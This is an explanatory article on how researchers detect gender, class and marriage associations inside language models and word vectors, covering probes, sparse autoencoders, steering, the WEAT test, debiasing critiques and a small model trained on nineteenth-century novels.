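# Gender, class and marriage inside language models: how these concepts are found and what they show about social bias

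## What it means for a language model to hold a social concept

A language model is a computer program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its builders adjust millions or billions of internal numbers until the predictions fit a very large body of writing. That writing is full of social facts and prejudices about who marries whom, which jobs go to which people, and what a daughter owes her parents. A program that predicts such text well has to learn some of these patterns, and they leave traces in the numbers it computes while making a prediction. Researchers have looked for traces of gender, class, family, marriage and duty in the word lists of older systems, in a small model trained only on nineteenth-century novels, and in the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. For class, they usually substitute socioeconomic status, meaning income, education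 and occupational rank. How much can be learned from these traces about the way a model treats people is a separate question.

### From text to hidden states

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In every layer two components read the current list and add something to it. The attention component brings in information from other tokens, so that in "the tired nurse" the list for "nurse" comes to reflect "tired". The second component, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately and often retrieves facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step as a sum:

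$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the list before layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the same list after attention has added to it. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. The result, $h_\ell$, is the token's hidden state at that layer, also called its activation. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state with a stored list for each word in its vocabulary and gives closer matches a higher probability.

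The opening "I asked the nurse a question, and" does not give the nurse's gender. Each layer of a language model produces a hidden state for "nurse" and another for "and". The model uses the final layer's hidden state for "and" to compute the probabilities of "she", "he" and "they" as the next word.

If the model does compute something about gender here, it is unlikely to do so in just one of the 4,096 numbers, because a single number usually responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for a direction. They treat the hidden state as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions and search for a line along which points shift from male to female. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the textbook example, in which the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman", so adding one fixed list of numbers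 turns a male word into its female counterpart.

The hypothesis in that title holds that models represent concepts as directions. Its strong form, which covers every concept a model uses, is false because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form covers only some concepts, and Lee and colleagues argue that it is very hard to refute, since success with one concept in one model doesn't guarantee success with another. They also warn that researchers use the word "gender" for different things. One group tested whether "king" can become "queen", while another studied gender bias with the nurse sentence above. A direction that separates kings from queens may or may not be related to the pronoun a model chooses for the nurse.

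### Reading and changing a hidden state

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands. If the hidden state for "nurse" were (1, 2) and the male-to-female direction were (0.6, 0.8), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results would give 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, which is how far "nurse" lies towards the female end.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from hidden states. They collect hidden states for examples with known labels, such as "king" and "aunt", and fit one weight to each number in the hidden state so that the weighted sum is positive for female examples and negative for male ones. If the fitted weights are (0.6, 0.8), "nurse" scores 2.2, which the standard logistic formula converts to a 90% probability of "female". When a probe does well on examples it has not seen, the property is decodable. It is less clear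 how accurate the probe must be. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes studies in which probes recovered a surprising amount of information from models with randomised internals, and others in which the probe could have memorised its examples. One remedy is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and compare the two accuracies. Low accuracy can also mislead, because the information may be present under a different description. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello, where linear probes for "black piece" against "white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%.

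Nobody specifies the concept in advance with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that represents a hidden state using a few active units, called features, from a much larger set. A toy SAE might have three features, with directions (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, −1). The encoder scores the hidden state (1, 2) against each direction, giving 2.2, 1 and −2. A sparsity rule then sets most of these scores to zero. Some SAEs keep only the few highest scores, while others add a penalty during training that grows with the total activation. If the toy SAE keeps only the highest score, the activations are 2.2, 0 and 0. The decoder multiplies each activation by its feature's direction and adds the results, giving (1.32, 1.76). This differs from the original hidden state by 0.32 and 0.24, so the squared reconstruction error is 0.16. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce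 this error over a very large number of hidden states.

SAEs don't name the features they find. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers usually gather the texts that activate a feature and have another language model propose a label. The label "female words" is therefore an interpretation of a list of examples, and "hospital staff" might have fitted as well. Real SAEs are also far from complete. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, the largest with about 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the hidden states, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The model could list every London borough, yet the researchers found features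 for only about 60% of them. Failing to find a feature for dowries, for example, would therefore be weak evidence that a model has no such concept.

Steering changes the hidden states that probes and SAEs read. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model runs. Subtracting three times the gender direction from (1, 2) gives (−0.8, −0.4), and the probe's score drops from 2.2 to −0.8, on the male side. The remaining layers then run on the altered numbers, and the researcher checks whether the output changes, for example whether "he" becomes more likely. The direction can come from a probe's weights, from an SAE feature, or from the difference between the average hidden states of two sets of texts. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction found on one kind of text often fails on another, and that steering can work through pathways largely unrelated to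 the concept the direction is named after.

Ablation is meant to remove the concept altogether. For a direction, the researcher subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it. In the toy case, this means subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (−0.32, 0.24) and a probe score of zero, favoring neither label. For an SAE feature, the researcher sets the activation to zero before the decoder runs. If the model's preference for "she" then shrinks, the deleted numbers were contributing to it. Barez and colleagues point out that if nothing changes, the model may never have relied on those numbers, or it may carry the same information somewhere else.

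### Decodable, used, harmful

The nurse sentence raises three separate questions: whether a probe can decode a gender from the hidden state at "nurse", whether the model uses that information to choose the next word, and whether that choice hurts anyone.

A 90% score shows only that gender can be decoded, meaning that the hidden state for "nurse" resembles those of female words in some respect. Belinkov stresses that the probe and the model are trained separately, so a successful probe establishes a correlation but not whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. He cites experiments in which researchers trained models on data where a property never varied. Tracking the property could not have helped these models in training, yet probes could still learn to predict it. A successful probe also doesn't identify what to intervene on. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream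 Linear Steering* (2026), a study of how models fail on medical questions, reports two sets of directions that differ clearly in geometry but sort three types of failure about equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5%, where chance is about a third.

Only interventions can show whether a model uses a concept. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active on text about gender imbalances in occupations. When they forced it on and asked Claude to continue "I asked the nurse a question, and", the model leaned towards female pronouns and also remarked that nursing had historically been a female profession. The feature can therefore influence the pronoun, but it is less clear whether it does so when the model runs normally, because the researchers had set it by hand. In a more drastic test, they raised a feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its highest observed value, and the model produced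 racist tirades. They note that this does not mean the model would write such things normally. Ablating a feature that is active at its natural strength is closer to a test of everyday use, although ablation can miss a feature's role if the model carries the same information elsewhere.

Measurements inside a language model cannot show by themselves whether an association causes harm, because that depends on what people use the model for and who it affects. When a model associates nurses with women and so continues a short story with "and she smiled", it is hard to say who is harmed, but the same association harms a male applicant if it lowers his ranking for a nursing post. Researchers disagree about how often associations inside a model affect such outcomes.

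### Words, statistics and this particular nurse

It helps to separate three things that a loose phrase like "the model associates nurses with women" runs together. (To say that a model "knows" something is shorthand here for saying that its outputs reliably fit the fact.)

The English word "wife" refers to a woman by definition. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) calls this factual gender and argues that a model should keep it, since without it a model could not identify the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. Most nurses are also women, but this is a statistic rather than part of the word's meaning. One of the texts that most strongly activate the feature in Claude puts the American ratio at roughly ten to one. A model that cannot reproduce this statistic lacks a fact about the world. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests for such knowledge by asking models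 directly which group has the highest rate of something, and counts the factually true answer as correct. It also poses scenarios about individuals, in which the group's rate should not decide the answer.

Assuming that a particular nurse is a woman means guessing about that person. If ten nurses in eleven are women, a model that gives "she" about 91% of the probability shared between "she" and "he" is predicting well. But if the model always writes its most probable word, it will call every nurse "she", and its stories will have no male nurses. Even an accurate probability can be a bad basis for a decision about an individual.

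Factual gender and stereotype are harder to separate in a model than on paper. Limisiewicz and colleagues gave three Llama models prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because" and "The king laughed because", subtracted the probability of "she" from that of "he", and estimated how much of the difference followed the word's factual gender and how much its stereotype. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the weights were 0.311 for factual gender and 0.234 for stereotype. They then edited the model with a method designed to remove the stereotype and protect the factual gender, but the method weakened both. The stereotype weight fell by 45%, to 0.128, and the factual weight fell by 40%, to 0.187. The other two models lost about half of the stereotype weight and a little over a third of the factual weight.

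### What "bias" means

*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) traces the word "bias" from an Old French term for a slant, through the weighted balls of English bowls, to statistics, where it means a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value. In research on language models, the word has at least three senses: a statistical association, such as "nurse" lying closer to female words than to male ones; a stereotype, which is a generalisation about a group that people apply to its members regardless of the individual; and unequal treatment, as when two applicants get different scores because of their gender. Researchers also distinguish types of bias by where they measure it. Internal bias is a stereotyped association in the model's hidden states, or a shift in those states caused by an irrelevant attribute. Output bias is a difference between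 groups in what the model writes or decides. Many papers call these intrinsic and extrinsic bias.

An association in a language model is not necessarily a fault. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) observe that a model has to register the link between women and shopping to recognise the stereotype. Treating groups differently can also be correct. The American military draft, for example, applies only to men, and a correct answer about it has to say so. Of the 37 fairness tests Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed, 32 rewarded models for treating all groups alike.

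The best-known criticism of this research comes from Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*. They reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that the papers often did not state what behaviour was objectionable, whom it harmed or why. About a third gave no apparent ethical reason for concern. "Racial bias" could mean that African American names lay near unpleasant words in a model's vocabulary, that sentiment scores changed with the names in a sentence, or that filters rated African American English as more offensive. Blodgett and colleagues distinguish allocational harms, where a system distributes jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, where it demeans a group or leaves it out. Thirty papers cited allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on word vectors were especially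 likely to measure an association inside the model and justify the work by a supposed effect on, for instance, résumé screening, without measuring that effect. The reviewers recommended stating what is harmful and to whom, and treating a demeaning portrayal as a harm in itself, even if it affects no hiring decision.

Researchers have followed this advice unevenly. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers from before and after it appeared, and judged that 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias; 94 of those came from the most recent five years. Their standard is strict, since they do not accept a purely mathematical definition. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025), a smaller review of work on cultural bias, found a concrete definition in 75% of its papers but specific examples of harm in only 35%. Four fifths of the papers Ghosh and Wilson reviewed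 deal with gender. Their headline figures also cover race or ethnicity, age, religion and nationality, but not class.

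## Gender and class as directions in word vectors

The idea that a direction can represent a social concept predates today's language models and comes from work on word vectors, also called word embeddings. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that a program computes for a word from a large body of text. Unlike a hidden state, the vector for "nurse" is the same in every sentence, so it blends every use of the word in that text. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers built gender and class directions from word vectors and checked them against surveys and census figures. They then found that removing the gender direction left most of the gender information in place.

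### From neighbouring words to a gender direction

Word2vec, the most widely used program of this kind, passes a window of about eight words over the text. In one version, it trains a small network to predict the middle word from the vectors of its neighbours, then adjusts the vectors after each prediction so that the correct word would score a little higher. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2018) gives the example of "doctor" and "lawyer", which end up close together if both appear near "work" or "job", even if they never appear together. Similarly, every context that "nurse" shares with "she" or "her" moves it slightly towards the female words.

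Counts of adjacent words can mislead, though they are simpler to produce than word vectors. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention what they find unusual, so these counts would make nursing a male occupation. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to explain why vectors do better. They draw on all the contexts in which "nurse" appears, and the vector for "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male".

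Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a gender direction, and one can then measure how far other words lie along it. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with vectors of 300 numbers that Google had trained on news articles. The occupations furthest towards "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those furthest towards "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege".

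A single pair of words gives an unreliable gender direction, because words have other uses. "Man" can be an exclamation or a verb, and "grandfather" is also a verb applied to regulations, while "grandmother" is not. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son, mother–father and Mary–John, and computed the difference between the two word vectors in each. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the line along which a set of points varies most. One line accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, which does not happen with ten random vectors, and they used this line as the gender direction.

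American crowd workers also rated each occupation as stereotypically female, male or neutral. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions along the she–he line. The correlation was higher, at 0.81, between those positions and the ones in a second set of vectors, which another program, GloVe, had learned from web pages.

The analogy in the title comes from the same arithmetic. The step from "man" to "woman" roughly matches the step from "king" to "queen", and also the step from "computer programmer" to "homemaker". When the researchers had a program generate 150 she–he analogies, at least half of the ten raters judged 72 appropriate and 29 stereotyped. Stereotyped analogies like the famous one in the title were therefore about a fifth of the total, which is a large share for text written mostly by professional journalists.

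### The Word Embedding Association Test

Bolukbasi and colleagues had to choose a line before they could measure anything. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published a test that needs only lists of words. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test in psychology, in which people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. Most people are quicker when flowers go with pleasant words than when insects do. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces speed with closeness between vectors. It takes two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as men's and women's names, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as career and family words. Each name $w$ gets an association score:

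$$s(w,A,B) = \mathrm{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a) - \mathrm{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The effect size compares the two sets of names:

$$d = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B) - \mathrm{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

This example uses one word per set and four invented vectors of length 1: "salary" is (1, 0), "wedding" is (0, 1), "John" is (0.8, 0.6) and "Amy" is (0.6, 0.8). The cosine of two vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. "John" has a cosine of 0.8 with "salary" and 0.6 with "wedding", so the score for "John" is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The score for "Amy" is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The difference between the two scores is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.2, so the effect size is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2.

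Two is the largest value the formula allows, and the result would also have been 2 if John had scored 0.002 and Amy −0.002. The effect size measures the gap between the two groups relative to the spread of the scores, so a tiny gap can produce a large value. If the test also included Paul, with a score of −0.1, and Joan, with 0.1, the averages would be 0.05 for the men and −0.05 for the women, the standard deviation would be about 0.16, and the effect size would drop to 0.63. The effect size also doesn't show which group the association comes from. If John scored 0.4 and Amy 0, the difference would again be 0.4 and the effect size 2, although Amy would be equally close to "salary" and "wedding".

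To see whether a result could be due to chance, the researcher pools the names, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and counts how often a split gives a larger difference than the original grouping does. With eight names on each side, there are 12,870 splits.

Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. They compared eight names of each gender with eight career words and eight family words. Men's names were closer to the career words and women's names to the family words, with an effect size of 1.81. Female words were also closer than male words to the arts, relative to mathematics (1.06) or science (1.24). About 39,000 people had taken the career–family test online, with an effect size of 0.72. These results don't show that the vectors are more than twice as biased as people, because the "subjects" in the vector test are words,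 and Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers directly.

A companion test compared the gender scores of 50 occupation words with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States in 2015, and found a correlation of 0.90. The vectors therefore contain a good deal of accurate information about employment, and we cannot tell from a high score for "nurse" how much of it reflects stereotype rather than employment.

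*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with the test's results, because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias. Several other measures show related patterns, so there is little doubt that a career–family association exists in English text, but the 1.81 is an unreliable estimate of its size.

### A century of printed English

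If word vectors reflect the text they were trained on, vectors trained on old text should reflect old attitudes. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) used existing sets of vectors for the decades from 1910 to 1990, each trained on American English from a single decade. They compared each occupation's distance from the average of the female words with its distance from the average of the male words, then compared the results with census figures.

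They first tried the method on the recent Google News vectors. The share of women in an occupation accounted for about half of the variation in its gender score (r² = 0.499), and occupations with equal numbers of men and women scored close to zero. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90, which corresponds to an r² of 0.81. The two groups used different vectors, occupations and formulas, so the gap gives some idea of how much those choices affect the result.

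The fit was looser in the historical vectors, with an r² of only 0.123 in the weakest decade. These vectors also consistently leaned towards men, so even occupations that employed as many women as men lay closer to the male words. But the average score across occupations followed the census well, and its lean towards men shrank steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s as women took up more of these jobs. A single regression line for all decades fit nearly as well as one adjusted for each decade (r² of 0.236 against 0.298), so a given score corresponded to about the same gender balance in 1920 as in 1980. Because the r² is low, the method is much better at following averages over time than at estimating the gender balance of any one occupation.

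Garg and colleagues also tested whether the vectors reflected stereotypes as well as employment figures. For each occupation, they calculated how far the crowd ratings collected by Bolukbasi and colleagues departed from what the census share of women would predict, then did the same for the vectors. The two sets of departures correlated at 0.811. When people rated a job as more feminine than its share of women would predict, the vectors usually did too, so they had picked up a stereotype from the text in addition to the employment figures.

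Their results for adjectives are more striking but rest on weaker checks. Surveys from 1977 and 1990 had asked people how strongly they associated 300 adjectives with men or women. For the 230 adjectives that appeared often enough in the historical texts, the vectors for the matching decades agreed only loosely with these answers (r² of about 0.1 at the low end). The researchers compared adjective scores between every pair of decades and found the sharpest break between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", slowly became more associated with women after 1960, at a rate that would have made them equally associated with men and women a little after 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no significant change. The adjective most associated with women was "charming" in 1910 and "maternal" in 1990.

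Garg and colleagues acknowledge that results for individual words are noisy. "Hysterical" was among the five most female adjectives in 1920 and ranked below the top hundred in 1990, but in the Google News vectors it is still more female than "emotional". Garg and colleagues also caution that text printed in 1910 may not represent what most people thought at the time. The same caution applies to any model trained on books from an earlier period.

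### Class as one direction, then several

English has a ready supply of word pairs that differ mainly in gender. It has fewer for class, and it is less obvious what they should be. In their 2018 draft, Kozlowski and colleagues built one class direction from pairs about money, such as rich–poor, richest–poorest and affluence–poverty. They used between six and ten pairs for each dimension and simply averaged the differences:

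$$\vec{v}_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left(\vec{p}_1 - \vec{p}_2\right)$$

Here $P$ is the set of pairs, and $\vec p_1$ and $\vec p_2$ are the vectors for the two words in a pair. The position of "opera" along this line indicates how strongly the text associates opera with the upper class.

To check these positions, they surveyed 398 Americans on a crowd-work site. Respondents rated 59 items, including foods, sports, vehicles, first names and kinds of music, from 0 to 100 on three scales: feminine to masculine, working class to upper class, and white to African American. They then compared the average ratings with four sets of word vectors, trained on news, web pages, Wikipedia and books. The correlations ran from 0.78 to 0.90 for gender and from 0.40 to 0.60 for class.

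Kozlowski and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower figures. They note that respondents disagreed more about class than about gender, and that the writers of the texts may have done so too. Writers and respondents may also have had different things in mind, or pairs such as rich–poor may capture class less well than he–she captures gender. The last reason looks particularly plausible, because the survey asked about the working class and the upper class while the word pairs were about wealth. A plumber may earn more than a violinist, but many people would still call the violin upper-class, for reasons that a rich–poor direction cannot represent.

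The published version of *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019) starts from the view, common among sociologists, that class combines affluence, education, occupation, status and cultivated taste. Each of these can have its own direction. Separate directions are useful for describing someone like the governess of a nineteenth-century novel, who has education and cultivation but no money. A single class direction puts her somewhere in the middle, next to people with whom she has little in common. Later studies that use one "class" or "socioeconomic status" label have the same problem, even when their models are far larger.

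The angle between the gender and class directions measures how closely the two concepts are associated. Two unrelated directions in a space of 300 dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. If the angle between "female" and "affluent" is clearly smaller than 90 degrees, words for women and words for wealth tend to appear in similar contexts. An angle depends only on relations within one set of vectors, so researchers can compare angles from separately trained sets. In the 2018 draft, Kozlowski and colleagues trained ten sets on American books, one for each decade of the twentieth century, and found slow but persistent changes in how gender and class related to each other. They also trained sets on British and American books from 1890 to 1910 and found subtle differences between the two countries in what marked a thing as feminine or upper-class.

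In the Google News vectors, gender accounts for 0.57% of the variation among words and class for 0.47%. No single direction accounts for more than 3.65%. A direction can therefore agree closely with people's judgements even though it accounts for very little of the variation.

Kozlowski and colleagues disagree with Bolukbasi and colleagues about whether to correct such associations. For a sociologist, a biased vector is accurate evidence about a biased culture, so there is rarely a reason to correct it. It may not be accurate evidence about anything else. For example, historians trace techno music to Black artists in 1980s Detroit, but both the vectors and the survey respondents placed it towards the white end of the scale.

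### Marriage and family words

This research mostly treats marriage as part of "family". The career–family test averages over eight family words: "home", "parents", "children", "family", "cousins", "marriage", "wedding" and "relatives". The same effect size could therefore come mainly from "wedding" or mainly from "children". Isolating marriage would require its own direction, perhaps built from pairs such as "married" and "unmarried".

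The word lists used to measure bias also contain some judgements about marriage and class. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), the first draft of the WEAT paper, prints the full lists, which come from the original psychology experiments. The pleasant words include "family" and "diploma", and the unpleasant words include "divorce" and "poverty". A group whose names often occur near talk of divorce or poverty will therefore score as less pleasant, even if the people who wrote the text express no dislike of its members.

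The career–family association also appears in languages other than English. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, a study of vectors from 82 language editions of Wikipedia and 75 languages of web text, found stronger gender stereotypes in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries. This result is hard to interpret, partly because the word lists were essentially translations of the English ones, and some cultures may not treat career and family as natural opposites the way American psychology does.

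*The Cinderella Complex* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) is the work closest to the marriage plot. It used word vectors to analyse the words around female and male characters in 7,226 books, 6,087 film synopses and 1,109 film scripts. In these stories women depended emotionally on men for a happy life, while the words around male characters had more to do with adventure. The pattern held across periods and types of story. A study of novels has to distinguish this pattern, which concerns what happens to characters in fiction, from the associations of "wife" or "nurse" in the news.

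### Removing the direction leaves the clusters

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove gender stereotypes but keep gender where it is part of a word's definition. Their method, called hard debiasing, takes every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", removes the component of its vector along the gender direction, and rescales the result to length 1. It also adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that "babysit" is equally far from both. The neutral words then have exactly zero bias when measured along the gender direction.

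They knew that gender could also affect how neutral words relate to each other, and called this indirect bias. For example, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their estimate gender accounts for 67% of its similarity to "softball". *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) later examined how much of this bias remains after debiasing.

An invented example shows why removing the gender direction might leave much of the bias in place. Suppose each word has three numbers, for gender, caring and command. "Nurse" is (0.4, 0.9, 0.1), "receptionist" is (0.5, 0.8, 0.2) and "captain" is (−0.4, 0.1, 0.9). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.94 between "nurse" and "receptionist" and 0.02 between "nurse" and "captain". If the gender number is set to zero in all three, the similarities become 0.74 and 0.18. "Nurse" is still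 much more similar to "receptionist" than to "captain", because the caring and command numbers correlate with gender.

Gonen and Goldberg found the same thing in real vectors. They removed words that are gendered by definition, took the 500 most male and 500 most female words that remained, and used a standard algorithm to sort their vectors into two groups without any gender information. The groups matched the words' gender lean 99.9% of the time before debiasing and 92.5% after. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 words with a strong gender lean and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the original lean of 88.9% of them from the debiased vectors and 98.3% from the untouched ones. The career–family association between names and words also remained highly significant after debiasing.

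They repeated the experiments with vectors from Zhao and colleagues' method, which pushes gender into the last number of each vector during training so that users can drop that number. The classifier did even better on these vectors, at 96.5%.

The experiments show that anyone with the debiased vectors can recover most of the gender information. This was the practical point, because Gonen and Goldberg worried that a résumé classifier could learn to prefer men from stereotypical words without ever using "he" or "she". But something other than gender may hold the clusters together. The most male words included "rookie", "journeyman" and "training camp", and the most female ones "bra" and "breastfeeding", so an algorithm that merely separated sport from clothing and childcare would get many of them right. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noted that "footballer" is close to "football" for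 reasons other than gender.

In their summary, the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it". This is a problem for any account in which gender is stored in that direction. A word's position along the direction is a good indicator of its gender associations, but changing the position leaves those associations in place. Ablation in large models faces the same difficulty.

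### What word vectors can show

Few researchers now study word vectors to learn about the language models people use. Hidden states depend on the sentence, so Kurita and colleagues rebuilt the association test around sentence templates. The researcher inserts the target and attribute words into these templates, as *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes. Researchers no longer regard hard debiasing as a cure, but they still use word vectors to analyze texts. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, used them alongside simple counts. Those counts would treat "he went to the doctor" as a sentence about a male doctor.

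The evidence is strongest for using word vectors to study the text they were trained on. If "nurse" lies near the words for women, the writers of that text used it in similar contexts to those words. To rank résumés or web pages, engineers have to feed the vectors into another program, which may use the gender information, ignore it or exaggerate it. They can't tell which from a projection or a WEAT score. Whether such scores go along with biased results in practice is a separate line of research. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave the hypothetical example of a search engine that ranks a student named John above an otherwise identical student named Mary in a search for computer scientists.

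## A model trained only on nineteenth-century novels

Word vectors are good evidence about the text they were trained on when researchers know what that text was. Researchers seldom know this for a large language model, because its developers gather text from all over the web and rarely publish the collection. Someone who finds women and marriage linked in the model's hidden states therefore can't say which books or websites are responsible. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, avoided this problem by training a small model on 37 novels from the age of Jane Austen and George Eliot. They then trained sparse autoencoders on its hidden states and looked for features that respond to gender, marriage, class and related themes.

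Mahran and Simbeck mainly want to learn about the text and use the model to read it, as Kozlowski and colleagues did with a century of American books. The first version of their paper, published on 24 September 2025, used only works by Austen. The second followed nine days later, with a larger corpus and some different results. A third came out in November with the same abstract as the second.

### The novels and the model

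The ten authors are Jane Austen, the three Brontë sisters, Elizabeth Gaskell, Fanny Burney, George Eliot, Maria Edgeworth, Mary Shelley and Susan Ferrier. The corpus begins in the late eighteenth century, with Burney's *Evelina* (1778). Gaskell and Edgeworth contribute eight books each, Austen six, and Emily Brontë, Shelley and Ferrier one each. Shelley's is *Lodore*, not *Frankenstein*. Mahran and Simbeck took the texts from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, removed prefaces and footnotes, and standardised the spelling. The corpus contains about 7.6 million tokens.

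The novels were chosen for their shared concerns: women's limited options in Austen, class and industry in Gaskell, and desire against social constraint in the Brontës. We should therefore expect the model to have features for women and marriage. The more informative results show which of these themes the model represents clearly and which overlap.

The model is a transformer with 8 layers and hidden states of 896 numbers each. According to the project's model card, *GPT & Prejudice*, it has about 124 million parameters, or roughly 16 for every token in the corpus, and can take in 256 tokens at a time. Each training run took at most two hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. The model only continues text, because Mahran and Simbeck did not train it to follow instructions.

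They measured how well it predicts text with perplexity, which is calculated from the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 60 would have a perplexity of 60, so lower is better. On text held out from the corpus, the model scored 60.4. On three novels by contemporaries it had never seen, Harriet Martineau, Julia Kavanagh and Mary Brunton, it scored 72.4. That is only a fifth worse, which suggests that much of what it learned applies to women's fiction of the period in general and not just to these ten authors. (The paper also gives a validation loss of 3.8, which by the usual formula corresponds to a perplexity of about 45. It doesn't explain the gap.)

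For comparison, Mahran and Simbeck cite a figure of 29.41 for the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, a model of similar size, on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. They warn that the two figures are not directly comparable because the models were tested on different text. The novel-trained model's writing is a better guide to its ability. Its sentences are grammatical and sound like the period, but their meaning soon drifts. In the sample they print, one character smiles faintly and tells another, "I hope you will not be able to stay with me."

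The researchers don't regard the model's incoherent prose as a problem, because they are studying its associations. This is reasonable for simple associations. A model can learn that "wife" and "fortune" occur in similar passages even if it can't hold a conversation. It is less likely to have learned things that take a whole chapter to show, such as a heroine's slow discovery that she has misjudged a man.

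### Eight sparse autoencoders

Mahran and Simbeck trained a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each of the model's eight layers. They split the novels into sentences, dropped those with fewer than five words or more than sixty, ran the rest through the model and saved the hidden states. The SAEs have 2,688 features each for the first two layers, 3,584 for layers 3 to 5, and 4,480 for the last three. The later ones are larger because deeper layers usually hold more abstract and tangled information. Each SAE keeps only the 50 highest activations and sets the others to zero, so between 1% and 2% of its features are active at once.

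The paper checks the SAEs by comparing each reconstructed hidden state with the original. The cosine similarity was 0.705 in layer 1, 0.897 in layer 4 and 0.828 in layer 8. The paper says it stays above 0.80 throughout, but this is true only from layer 2 onwards. Squaring the cosine gives a rough upper limit on how much of the hidden state the reconstruction captures: about half in layer 1, 80% in layer 4 and 69% in layer 8. These figures are not unusual, since the much larger SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude left up to 35% unexplained, but the features still leave out a good deal of what the model computes.

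### From prompts to concepts

An SAE's features come without names. To identify them, Mahran and Simbeck wrote 665 short prompts and marked each one by hand with the concepts it expresses, rather than asking another language model to label the features. The eleven concepts are female, male, family, marriage, wealth, emotion, love, scandal, duty, class and society. A prompt can have several labels. "The girl" has only the label female, while "His wife" has marriage, female and, because of "his", male. They describe the set as balanced across the concepts.

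All the later results depend on this list of concepts. Clergymen are common in these novels, but religion isn't on the list, so a feature that responds to them would have to be labelled "male" or "society" or be left out. Mahran and Simbeck acknowledge that including religion, education or politics might have revealed other patterns. They see being able to choose the concepts as a strength, since an employer could use gender, promotion and salary instead, for example, but they have not tried this.

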